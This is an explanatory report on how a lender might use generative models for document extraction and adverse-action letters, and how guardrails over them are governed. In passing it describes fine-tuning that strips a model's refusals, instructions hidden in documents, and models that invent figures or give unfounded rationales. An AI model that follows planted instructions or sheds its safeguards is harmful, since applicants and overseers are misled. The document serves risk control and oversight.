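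Retrying also breaks the guarantee, because the guarantee covers only one draft per application. If the lender generates up to eight drafts and accepts any that passes, a 10% limit on wrongly accepting each draft allows up to 57% of hopeless applications through, assuming errors are independent. To keep the guarantee, the lender has to run the same retry procedure on the 99 applications and use the highest score from each.

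Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over possible sets of 99 files, so the true rate for any one threshold could easily be 7% or 13%. It is also an average over applicants. If 85% of bad files had documents in English and the lender accepted 5% of those, it could accept 38% of the other bad files and still average 10%. Setting a separate threshold for each group fixes the second problem, but requires a set of bad files from each group.

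The guarantee also places no limit on false blocks. A scorer that produced random numbers would meet the 10% limit by rejecting 90% of all files, including 8,820 sound ones a month. When a vendor advertises a conformal guarantee, the lender should ask what share of sound files the system accepts at that limit.

### Models that guess instead of abstaining

A generative model can also abstain without a scorer, by stating that it can't find the answer. Leading models differ widely in how often they do. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, asks them factual questions on many subjects and measures how often they give a wrong answer when they should have declined. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this hallucination rate as

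> wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rate on the same version of the test was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

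More knowledgeable models don't necessarily guess less. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, answering 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was 67, so it answered about 12% wrong, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model could get a rate of zero by declining every question, so a firm should look at accuracy and the hallucination rate together.

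The rate can also change sharply from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, on an earlier version of the test whose scores are not comparable with the current ones. A lender that switches generators should repeat its calibration, because a score that corresponded to an 8% risk with the old generator may correspond to a different risk with the new one.

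The test measures recall of facts without documents, so its rates may not carry over to reading bank statements. If they did, 100 applications with unreadable payslips would produce 59 invented incomes with one model and 4 with another. The lender can measure this by blurring payslips from old applications and counting how often each model still returns a figure. Like the list of reason codes, the income field needs a value such as "not found", so that the format rule doesn't force the model to guess. Code can then hold the application and send a request for a clearer copy.

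## Keeping the decision in a separate validated model

The imaginary lender uses its generative model only to read the documents and word the letter. Its scorecard and ordinary code determine the outcome and the reasons. How much this separation protects applicants depends on what the model passes to the scorecard and how the letter describes the result.

### From bank statement to letter

| Step | What does the work | What it passes on |
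|---|---|---|
| Extract | Generative model | Income, debt payments and time in job, with page references |
| Score | Scorecard | A total number of points |
| Decide | Fixed rules in code | Approval or refusal |
| Select reasons | Code that compares points | Up to four reason codes |
| Word the letter | Generative model or template | A letter to the applicant |

A generative model is most useful for extraction when the answer depends on wording. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026) tested language models on documents at the German central bank. An older system performed best on simple fields such as currency, but did worse than the language models on fields such as how a security is redeemed at maturity. A lender faces the same kind of problem with employers' letters.

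The extracted fields then go to the scorecard. This one has only four characteristics, and its points are illustrative. The last column shows how the applicant whose brother sent her $900 scores when her correct income is used.

| Characteristic | Points available | Her points |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments as a share of income | 60 up to 40%, 30 above | 30 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | 70 for none, 45 for one, 20 for more | 45 |
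| Length of credit history | 50 for over five years, 35 for two to five, 15 for less | 35 |
| Time in current job | 40 for two years or more, 25 for less | 40 |
| Total | | 150 |

Lenders derive such points from past loans. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) describe the usual method in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. Each band gets a weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the share of defaulters in the band divided by the share of repayers in it. A regression then determines how much each characteristic counts. If 60% of defaulters but only 30% of repayers had debt payments above 40% of income, that band's weight would be ln(0.60 / 0.30) = 0.69, and applicants in it would lose points.

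Fixed rules, written in code, turn the score into an outcome. This lender's rules are to refuse anyone in bankruptcy and approve everyone else who scores 160 or more. The applicant scores 150 on her true income, so the lender refuses her. If the model counts the $900 as income, her debt payments appear to be below the 40% limit, so she scores 180 and the lender approves her.

The missed payments and credit history come straight from a credit bureau, so the model can't alter them. Its extraction errors can change the debt line by up to 30 points and the job line by up to 15, so the lender knows before processing any files that these errors can shift a score by at most 45 points.

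A language model can also help write the rules instead of reading each file. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a design in which a model drafts rules from legal texts, with citations, and a solver applies them to applicants. Staff can check the model's work once, before it affects anyone.

### Computing the reasons

Code also selects the reasons for a refusal, by comparing the applicant's points with other people's. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lets the lender measure how far the applicant fell below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. It also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results.

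| Characteristic | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | 30 | 52 | 22 | 50 | 20 |
| Missed payments | 45 | 57 | 12 | 66 | 21 |
| Credit history | 35 | 25 | −10 | 36 | 1 |
| Time in job | 40 | 29 | −11 | 34 | −6 |
| Total | 150 | 163 | 13 | 186 | 36 |

Her main reason is debt in one comparison and missed payments in the other, although neither her record nor the scorecard has changed. Sudjianto and Burakov found the same effect in a simulation. One applicant's largest shortfall came from a recent serious delinquency when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed, but from heavy use of available credit when the comparison was with people who passed with similar delinquencies. A lender should therefore choose its comparison group in advance, or staff could pick whichever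 reason is more convenient.

The reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender also cannot simply copy the factors that come with a bureau's credit score, because the CFPB does not accept them as reasons for the decision. Those factors explain the score rather than the lender's decision. According to myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*, even people with very high scores receive them, generally because they fell just short of the maximum points for some characteristic.

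Subtracting points works because a scorecard is a sum. Many lenders now use models in which characteristics interact, so how much a missed payment lowers the score may depend on how much the applicant owes. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) handles these interactions with a method called Baseline Shapley, which takes the record of someone the lender approved, replaces that person's values with the applicant's one at a time, and averages each characteristic's effect over every possible order.

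Suppose high debt or a missed payment alone would lower a score by 10 points, but both together lower it by 40. If debt is counted first, it accounts for 10 points and the missed payment for 30. Counting the missed payment first reverses these figures, so each factor gets 20 points on average. Before calculating these averages, lenders group related inputs into factors an applicant would recognise. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of combining several measures of credit history.

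Asking a language model for the reasons is a poor substitute for this arithmetic. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, three language models received an applicant's data and the predicted risk, and had to name the four factors that mattered most to the credit model. On average, 6% to 23% of their choices were right. Two worked examples raised the best result to 52% for a simple logistic regression and 38% for a more complex model.

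### How influence leaks back

Separating the decision from the generative model limits the model's influence but doesn't remove it, most obviously because the model can still misread the figures used in the decision. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports that GPT-5 got 94.9% of fields right when extracting financial entities, but got every field right in only 70% of documents. In a later benchmark, also called *ExtractBench*, one model made an ordinary slip on a typewritten form. It skipped a value and moved the next ones down a line, so a total of 60,922 appeared in the field where 17 belonged. On a bank statement, the same mistake could record a rent payment as a wage.

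The model can also change a score without misreading anything, if it chooses which documents to use. Suppose a seasonal worker pays $1,100 a month on her debts, and her monthly income averages $3,000 over the summer and $2,500 over six months. Her debt payments are 37% of income using only the summer statements and 44% using the full set, which makes a difference of 30 points in her score. Every figure in either case file would match its source, so both files would pass a groundedness check. The lender can prevent this by having code select the documents, for instance the six most recent statements, and reject any file that leaves one out.

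Notes to staff let the model influence decisions without going through the scorecard. Suppose an underwriter also reviews self-employed applicants and may refuse one who passed the scorecard, and the model writes a page on each applicant for that review. A note that opens with two late invoices and mentions a full order book only in the last line could lead the underwriter to refuse the applicant, even if it doesn't recommend refusal. The stated reasons would change as well, because when an applicant passes the scorecard but fails the underwriter's review, the CFPB requires the reasons to come from what the underwriter reviewed.

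Well-written notes make this harder to notice. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) trained a small model to decide mortgage applications and write rationales. Loan professionals rated its rationales higher than the untrained model's on risk relevance and on how appropriate the decision seemed. That is useful when the decision is right, but in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) argue that fluency makes an unfounded credit rationale more persuasive than the correct one. The lender could limit the note to a fixed list of facts, in a fixed order, with page references and no recommendation.

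### When the letter departs from the reasons

The letter can misstate a decision even when every earlier step was correct. Language models can easily copy a list of reasons. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, the three models received the computed ranking and had to return it as a list. They made one error in 3,000 outputs, writing "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years".

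Prose is harder, because the model also has to state whether each factor helped or hurt. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) gave five models the three most important factors behind each adverse decision and asked them to explain the decision to the person affected. On German loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction right for 98% of factors, GPT-4.1 for 92.7% and GPT-4o mini for 60.5%.

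Most of the errors involved giving a factor in the applicant's favour as a reason for the refusal. In the German data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, and GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". Even a reviewer with lending experience may well accept one, because it matches what most people believe about credit.

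These mistakes can also affect some groups more than others. On data about Saudi employees, GPT-4o mini correctly described whether the most important factor helped or hurt the person for 37% of women and 70% of men. More of the women had one to five years' experience, which counted in their favour but which the model nearly always described as a weakness. The gap did not come from the person's sex itself, so hiding it from the model would not fix the problem. The two most faithful models showed no such gaps.

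Restricting the prompt is not enough either. Pratama and Tseng gave a very small model four factors, along with the direction in which each changed the risk, and told it to describe those effects. In the case they audited, it reversed three of the four directions. They conclude that a lender has to check the finished text. The simplest solution is the template of approved sentences described earlier. The CFPB's sample letter for scored applications works this way, with lines such as "Insufficient credit experience".

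Even a letter that gives a true reason may not help the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing with assets above the limit and a home it could live in. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets, so if the family reduced them and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home. To be useful, an explanation has to name, for every separate ground for refusal, at least one fact the applicant could change.

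Arunkumar V tested 20 models on cases with more than one ground for refusal. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave one true reason in full, the person would still have been refused after fixing everything the explanation named. Asking the model to list every rule helped every open model that had room to improve. The lender has the same problem with a bankrupt applicant who also scores 150, so its code should record both grounds instead of stopping at the bankruptcy rule.

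### Measuring influence with the flip rate

The lender can measure how much the extracted data affects its decisions by rerunning past cases. Staff who have not seen the model's figures read the original documents and enter the correct values. The same scorecard and rules then process each case again, and the flip rate is the share of decisions that change:

> flip rate = (1/n) Σ [D(gᵢ, zᵢ) ≠ D(vᵢ, zᵢ)]

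D is the scorecard with its rules, gᵢ is what the model extracted for case i, vᵢ is the verified data and zᵢ is all other inputs, such as the bureau record. The bracket equals 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 when they match.

In an illustrative run, the lender uses verified data to rescore 1,000 past cases that had scored within 20 points of the cut-off, and 37 decisions change. In 30 of them, the model's output had led the lender to refuse someone it would have approved on the verified data. In the other 7, the lender had approved someone it should have refused, like the applicant with the $900 transfer.

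The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. If errors were equally likely to help or hurt applicants, a split as uneven as 30 to 7 would occur less than once in a thousand runs. Perhaps the model overlooks second wages more often than it counts gifts as income. A lender that compared only approval rates would see a net change of 23 cases and miss the other 14, because they cancel out.

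Flips cluster near the cut-off because an error changes the decision only if it removes more points than the applicant has to spare. An applicant with a verified score of 160 and full points for debt and time in job would be refused after losing either the 15 points for time in job or the 30 points for debt. At 180, only the debt error would cause a refusal on its own. At 205, the applicant would pass even with both errors, since 205 − 45 = 160.

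The 3.7% therefore applies only to cases near the cut-off. If 3,000 of the 10,000 monthly applications score in that range, errors will flip about 111 of those decisions a month, 90 of them into wrongful refusals. They will also flip a few decisions further from the cut-off. Many of the remaining errors in the lender's 200 bad files change the interest rate or the stated reasons, not the decision. At six minutes a file, confirming the extracted figures for those 3,000 applications would take 300 hours a month.

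With a sample of 1,000, the true rate in this range could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5% to 4.9%. The lender should also calculate the rate separately for groups such as applicants with documents in Spanish, since their rate could be much higher.

The flip rate doesn't measure the effect of letters, which are written after the decision, or of notes, because code can't rerun an underwriter's decision. To measure the effect of notes, the lender could withhold them from a random half of the self-employed cases and compare refusal rates. With 400 cases in each half, a difference as large as 30% refused with notes and 20% without would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

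### When language models judge the loan themselves

Researchers have also tested letting a language model decide on loan applications directly, without a scorecard. In an early experiment, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real US mortgage applications and made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often when the application described the borrower as Black instead of white. The gap was 13.3 points for borrowers with below-average credit scores. Across all the applications, the model also suggested interest rates that were on average 0.35 percentage points higher for Black borrowers.

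A lender would not normally state an applicant's race, but the researchers also found disparities when only a name or a city hinted at it. They saw similar patterns in eight models from three companies. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates to 0.14 points.

Later work suggests that remedy is unreliable. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 mortgage applications that real lenders had refused. Each model received every application twice with the same finances, once with its actual neighbourhood and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four refused the original version significantly more often. The largest gap was for mostly Hispanic areas of New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of the originals and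 34.0% of the matched versions.

The researchers then added instructions against bias. The table gives the average gap in refusals, in percentage points.

| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

No instruction reduced the gap for every model. The fourth model, Mistral 7B, had almost no gap in its decisions but a large gap in the reasons it gave for them. When it refused both versions of an application from a mostly Hispanic part of New York, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the matched versions. Some of the models' reasons had no basis in the data. For example, the finance model cited credit history more often for minority areas, although the prompt contained no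 credit history.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts left out credit scores and savings, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. The prompts also stated the minority share of the population as a number. A lender could delete that field, but the applicant's name and address would still be in the documents.

Other tests found different results about who is at a disadvantage. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) compared mortgage applications with typically Black and typically white names and found no significant difference in approvals. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests include a $10,000 loan application with fixed finances, reports a disparity in a different direction. The studies used different models, prompts and signals of race, so a lender can't assume any of their results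 apply to its own system. It would have to run the paired test itself and repeat it after each change of model or prompt.

Language models can also be inaccurate at classifying credit risk. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) tested a language model on home-equity credit records, half of them good risks and half bad. Without training for the task, the model labelled 81% of the records "at risk" and did about as well as chance.

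### The case for letting the model decide

Training can close much of that accuracy gap. The small model that Cheng and colleagues trained on mortgage data had an F1 score of 0.897, compared with 0.730 for GPT-5 without such training. It came close to the best conventional methods. But the data recorded what lenders had decided, not whether borrowers repaid, so a model that reproduces those decisions well will also repeat the lenders' mistakes.

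Bowen and colleagues provide better evidence on repayment. When they left race out, GPT-4 Turbo's suggested interest rates correlated strongly with real lenders' rates. The suggested rates also helped predict which borrowers would fall behind on payments, even after accounting for the lenders' pricing. A model not trained specifically for lending may therefore capture some information about risk that the lenders' rates did not reflect.

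The strongest argument for direct use is that a scorecard cannot use evidence it has no field for. Suppose the applicant with the $900 transfer missed her one payment because her bank cancelled a standing order by mistake, and the bank has admitted this in a letter. The scorecard still takes off 25 points. With her true income and without that deduction, she would score 175 and get the loan. A language model that read the whole folder could take the letter into account, as a good underwriter would.

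The lender can get some of this benefit and keep the scorecard. The generative model could extract a new field, "missed payment due to a documented bank error", and the lender could give the field points after testing what it predicts on past loans. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* similarly used a language model to propose features for a readable list of thresholds, each of which a credit officer can check against a credit report. The resulting predictions were no longer skewed towards one answer.

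This works only for evidence common enough to test. If 40 past borrowers had such a letter and 5% of borrowers normally default, the lender would expect two defaults among them, and it would learn almost nothing from seeing one or three. For rare evidence, the lender chooses between an underwriter who can explain how much weight the letter deserved and a language model whose weighting nobody has validated.

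A lender could test a language model by having it score every application in the background while the scorecard continues to decide. This would show how well the model predicts repayment among people the scorecard approved. But the case for letting the model decide rests mainly on people the scorecard refuses, and the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. To find out, it would have to approve a small random sample of the applicants whom the model would accept and the scorecard would refuse, and bear the losses from any who defaulted.

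## Who can set, tune and switch off guardrails

Every control described so far has settings that someone can change. The imaginary lender, for example, sends files that score below 700 to its staff. If the team that runs the document reader can edit that threshold, it could lower it to 500 to clear a backlog. About 45 more bad files a month would then get through, and nobody outside the team would know why.

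Control over a guardrail consists of the powers to write its policy, tune it and enforce it. The policy sets out what the guardrail must achieve, for instance that a person checks every file with more than a 6.25% risk of error. Tuning means choosing the settings that put the policy into effect, such as the cut-off of 700. Enforcing means stopping other people from changing those settings or sending work around the guardrail.

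| Who | Writing the policy | Tuning the settings | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Sets terms of use and trains the model's behaviour | Sets defaults and fixes some filters | Blocks outputs and suspends accounts |
| Cloud platform | Supplies standard guardrails | Decides which changes need its approval | Runs filters outside the model |
| Lender's central risk function | Sets the lender's own rules and minimum standards | Approves looser settings | Controls the administrator accounts |
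| Product team | Writes system instructions within those rules | Proposes changes and can add stricter checks | Builds the checks into its application |
| End user, such as a loan officer | None | None, unless the team offers a choice | None, but can report errors |
| Government | Makes laws | Rarely any | Fines firms or orders a model off the market |

### What providers require of their customers

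A provider's usage policy is the part of the contract that limits what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has special requirements for "high-risk" recommendations in areas such as credit, insurance, housing and employment. Before a firm acts on such a recommendation, a qualified person with the authority to change it must review it. The firm must also tell the person affected that it used AI, but it need not say which model.

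In credit, these requirements cover approving or refusing a loan, setting its amount or rate, and assessing creditworthiness for such a decision. Anthropic waives the review for some wholly favourable outcomes, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for loan approvals. A mistaken approval can harm the borrower too. If the lender let Claude, Anthropic's model, recommend outcomes, staff would have to review all 10,000 applications a month, not just the refusals.

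The lender's actual design probably avoids this requirement. Anthropic exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation, as well as fixed rules that do not require the model to judge the individual. A model that copies figures into a scorecard seems to be exempt, but one that advises an underwriter to refuse someone is not.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, instead prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and name credit and insurance among those areas. They contain no exemption for fixed rules. If the lender used an OpenAI model to read documents and its scorecard then refused applicants automatically, OpenAI could treat the whole process as a prohibited automation. One provider might therefore accept a design that the other prohibits, so the lender should ask each for a written answer.

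Both policies also restrict how a lender can build and test its guardrails. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic prohibits deliberate attempts to bypass its safeguards without its permission, so a lender should get permission before attacking its own chatbot to find weaknesses. Many developers train guard models on labels from larger language models, as Hoover and colleagues did with DynaGuard, but Anthropic requires permission to train any AI model on its models' outputs. OpenAI restricts such training for models meant as substitutes for its own.

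Providers can enforce some of these terms better than others. Anthropic monitors use and can limit or end a customer's access, and OpenAI can also withdraw access. But neither can easily tell whether a loan officer read a file before approving it, so enforcing the human review requirement depends mostly on the lender's own controls.

### Whose instructions the model follows

Providers also train their models to rank instructions. OpenAI has described a "chain of command" in which its own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Many of OpenAI's guidelines are defaults that developers and users can override. At the lender, the product team is the developer and a loan officer is the user. If the system instructions limit the model to reading documents and a loan officer asks whether to approve an applicant, the model should decline. Text in a bank statement comes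 from none of the three, so the model should treat it as information, not an instruction.

In March 2026 OpenAI defended this ranking, arguing that models should not decide which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society. In October it reorganised the underlying document, the Model Spec, around five values, but kept firm boundaries set by OpenAI itself.

Like other trained behaviour, this ranking can fail. The product team can also rewrite the system instructions at any time unless someone else controls the file.

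### Filters that customers can weaken

Cloud platforms run filters outside the model, and customers can adjust many of these filters. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes the options in the older version of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications.

| Filter | Default | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm | On, blocking medium and high severity | Only customers with Microsoft's approval |
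| Attacks typed by the user | On | Any customer |
| Instructions hidden in documents | Off | Any customer |
| Groundedness (in preview) | Off | Any customer |

The filters that Microsoft protects most strongly are the least important for a system that reads documents. The two filters for hidden instructions and invented facts are off until the lender turns them on, and both require the lender to mark which parts of the prompt are documents. A lender that accepted the defaults could truthfully report that it had content filters and still have no defence against either failure.

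The protected filters can also cause false blocks. If an applicant explains two missed payments in a letter that describes an assault by a former partner, a violence filter might block the file. Any customer can set the filter to block only high-severity content, but turning it off, or having it label content without blocking, requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" can apply for that, and Microsoft was not accepting new ones when it published the page. The lender should send such files to staff instead of rejecting them, because these applicants may be among the most vulnerable.

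Google leaves more to the customer. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the adjustable filters for harmful content are off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards. Other filters are fixed, including one that stops responses containing sensitive personal information. That filter could block a lender's model from copying personal details out of bank statements, so the lender should test real documents before choosing the service. Gemini's built-in protections against severe harms, such as cyberattacks, are also always active, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*.

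### Enforcing a minimum across the organisation

A central risk function can't inspect every application daily, so cloud platforms let it set a guardrail once for many teams. The platforms differ in whose setting takes priority.

| Platform | When settings conflict | What the central team can do |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | The strictest applies | Impose a guardrail that other accounts cannot edit |
| Microsoft | An agent's guardrail replaces its model's, and one named in a request replaces the deployment's | Find weak settings and ask teams to fix them |
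| Google Cloud | A project's settings override those of the organisation | Set a minimum, and restrict who can change it |

AWS offers the firmest control. A firm's management account can impose one guardrail on every model call made through Bedrock, the AWS service for running models (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*). The guardrail has a fixed version number, and other accounts can't modify it. If a team adds its own guardrail, it applies in addition to the firm's (*Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements*, 2026).

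Central enforcement still has gaps. Applications can tag parts of a prompt for checking, so a team could leave the risky part untagged. The preview instructions recommended ignoring the tags to prevent this, but the accompanying sample code applied them, so an administrator who copied it would have left the gap open. The released version offers a "comprehensive" setting that checks everything regardless of tags. Administrators can also exempt particular models, and the logic-based Automated Reasoning checks do not work with central enforcement.

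Central control also means that one mistake can affect many accounts. AWS warns that if an administrator enters the wrong guardrail identifier, the affected accounts may be unable to use the models. One typing error could stop every document reader at the lender, so the administrator should try each change on a single account first.

Microsoft's central policies mostly detect problems rather than prevent them. A policy can set minimum filters for a whole subscription, and Microsoft shows which deployments fall short, with a button to fix each one. According to Microsoft's list, the built-in policies on filter levels can only audit deployments, so a weak filter could stay in use until someone reads the report. The built-in policy on approved models can also refuse a deployment.

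A team can also weaken protection on Microsoft's platform by accident. When a model is part of an agent that has its own guardrail, Microsoft applies only the agent's. If that guardrail doesn't check calls to other software, those calls go unscanned. Groundedness checks don't yet work for agents, so adding one to the agent's guardrail has no effect. According to Microsoft's documentation, application code can also name a different guardrail for a single request. A lax guardrail left over from testing could therefore be used in decisions about real applicants, which is a good reason to delete it.

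Google Cloud calls the minimum a floor setting. Teams can't create a screening template that is less strict than the floor that applies to them. But a project can replace or disable an inherited floor, according to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*. This requires the administrator role for that setting, so if the lender gives the role to the product team, that team can override the organisation's floor.

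The strictest arrangement isn't always best, because under the AWS rule a team that reads hardship letters cannot exempt itself from a violence filter that the lender chose for its public chatbot. The central guardrail should therefore contain only checks that suit every application, and the risk function should set the rest case by case. None of these systems covers calls that bypass the platform, such as those made through a team's direct contract with a provider or an employee's personal chatbot. To limit such calls, the lender has to control access keys, purchasing and its own network.

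### Open models and fine-tuning

A lender that runs an open model on its own computers controls when the model changes and which outside filters apply, and no provider can suspend its access. The lender can also retrain the model for its own task, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples. Some providers also let customers fine-tune hosted models.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals that the provider trained in. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service. Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made the model comply with nearly any harmful request. Ordinary data also weakened its refusals, though less, which is more worrying for an honest firm. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a common set of instructions and helpful answers, raised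 the share of test requests that got harmful responses from about 6% to about 32%.

This happens because fine-tuning trains the model to produce answers like those in the examples. If the examples always comply, nothing preserves the model's old refusals unless the trainer adds examples of refusing. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model and newer ones may be more robust, so these rates may not hold for them.

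For a model that reads documents, the more likely harm from fine-tuning is a loss of useful caution. Suppose the lender fine-tunes its model on 5,000 past case files, all with an income filled in. The model could learn that the income field always contains a number and stop returning "not found" for unreadable payslips. The lender should include unreadable documents in the training set and repeat all its tests after each round of fine-tuning, including tests of behaviour it did not intend to change. It should also restrict who can fine-tune the model, because fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour without any change to the filters.

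### Updates, pinned versions and contracts

A hosted model's behaviour can change even if the lender changes nothing. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article, points out that vendors update their leading models continuously. A general model name may start to refer to a newer version, or the provider may adjust a filter or a default. If a lender relied on Google's default filters and switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash from a model that had them on, it would have lost them without editing its settings.

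Version pinning reduces this risk. The lender requests a specific, dated version of the model instead of the newest one, and does the same for the guard model, the system instructions and the thresholds. On Google Cloud, pinning the model also pins its adjustable content filters, because Google doesn't update them for a version it has already released. Pinning lets the lender choose when to change versions, but only until the provider retires the old one, and a pinned model keeps its known faults.

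A contract can extend that period. The lender could ask for a minimum time before the provider retires a version, a period when the old and new versions both run, notice of changes to filters, and permission to test the safeguards. Notice periods matter because recalibration takes time. OpenAI announced its current usage policies on 21 October 2026, 30 days before they took effect. The 495 hours of checking needed for a new conformal threshold would occupy three people for that whole month.

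Terms also change in substance. Anthropic used to require review only where outputs reached consumers, not between businesses. Its current policy applies to anyone who uses its models for a high-risk recommendation. Anthropic emails customers about updates to its terms, so someone at the lender has to read those emails and compare the new terms with every use of the model.

No contract with a provider can rule out a government order. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The imaginary lender would receive about 6,300 applications in those 19 days.

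The lender therefore needs a fallback, such as a second provider, an open model on its own computers, or enough trained staff to enter the figures by hand. It has to prepare a second model in advance, with its own tests and threshold. It should also check the second provider's usage policy, because a process that is acceptable with Claude could need a person to review every refusal if the lender switches to an OpenAI model.

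### A request for a lower threshold

Suppose staff review files that score below 700, and the product team asks to lower this cut-off to 500. Staff would then review 300 files a month instead of 1,000. The team argues that reviewers find nothing wrong in 94% of files scoring 500 to 699, and that applicants wait two days for these checks. The figures are illustrative.

The team can propose the change, but validation staff who report to a different manager test it. They recheck last month's 700 files in that range against the original documents, which takes about 70 hours. They also split the results by document type, which the team had not done.

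| Files | Number | Bad | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 600 to 699, downloaded documents | 340 | 10 | 2.9% |
| Score 600 to 699, photographed documents | 60 | 8 | 13.3% |
| Score 500 to 599 | 300 | 38 | 12.7% |

The lender's policy requires a review when the risk of error is above 6.25%. The head of model risk therefore refuses the cut-off of 500 but approves 600 for files with downloaded documents only. Staff will review 660 files a month and save 34 hours. About eight more bad files will get through, because reviewers would have caught roughly 80% of the errors in the files they no longer review. The approval includes the expected number of extra bad files, so that whoever signs it knowingly accepts them along with the time saved.

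If the team thinks 6.25% is itself too strict, it has to request a policy change. That request should go to a more senior committee, because the decision depends on how much weight the lender gives to harm suffered by applicants. Otherwise, a team could get a new policy approved as a routine adjustment.

An administrator outside the product team then applies the change. The threshold sits in a numbered configuration that the team can read but not edit. The administrator first tests the change on a copy of the system. Microsoft advises this for its own guardrails because a new one takes effect as soon as it is assigned.

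The change record contains the old and new settings, the test results, the date, and who proposed, tested and approved the change. Each application's log stores the configuration number, so if the lender later finds that the test was flawed, it can identify every applicant whose file skipped review because of the change.

Reversing the change should be easier than making it. The duty manager can restore the previous configuration at any hour without a signature and explain why the next day. The approval also requires staff to check 100 of the newly released files each month, and the manager to restore the old setting if more than six are bad. A stricter setting has a downside too, since it sends 340 files a month back to the queue, so the manager may restore only a configuration that the risk function has already approved.

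The approval expires after six months, or earlier if the lender changes its generative model or its scorer. The cut-off then returns to 700 unless someone renews the approval with new test results.

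## Human review of model outputs

The guard model in the earlier example flags 670 of the lender's 10,000 monthly case files, and 180 of those contain an error that matters. The outcome for each flagged file then depends on the staff who review it. These reviewers are part of the control system, and they too can miss errors and block sound files. The lender can measure how often they do each.

If reviewers correct 80% of the 180 bad files the guard flags, they fix 144 and miss 36. The guard misses another 20, so 56 of the month's 200 bad files remain. If reviewers correct only 30%, 146 remain. A 30% rate is realistic for some work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Reviewers can also add errors to sound files, about ten if they wrongly alter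 2% of the 490 false alarms.

Detecting errors is less useful when reviewers fail to correct them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on US food benefits. In the simulation, raising reviewers' success at correcting flagged errors from 80% to 100% helped the same number of jurisdictions as raising the AI's detection rate from 80% to 100%.

### Approving each output or watching many

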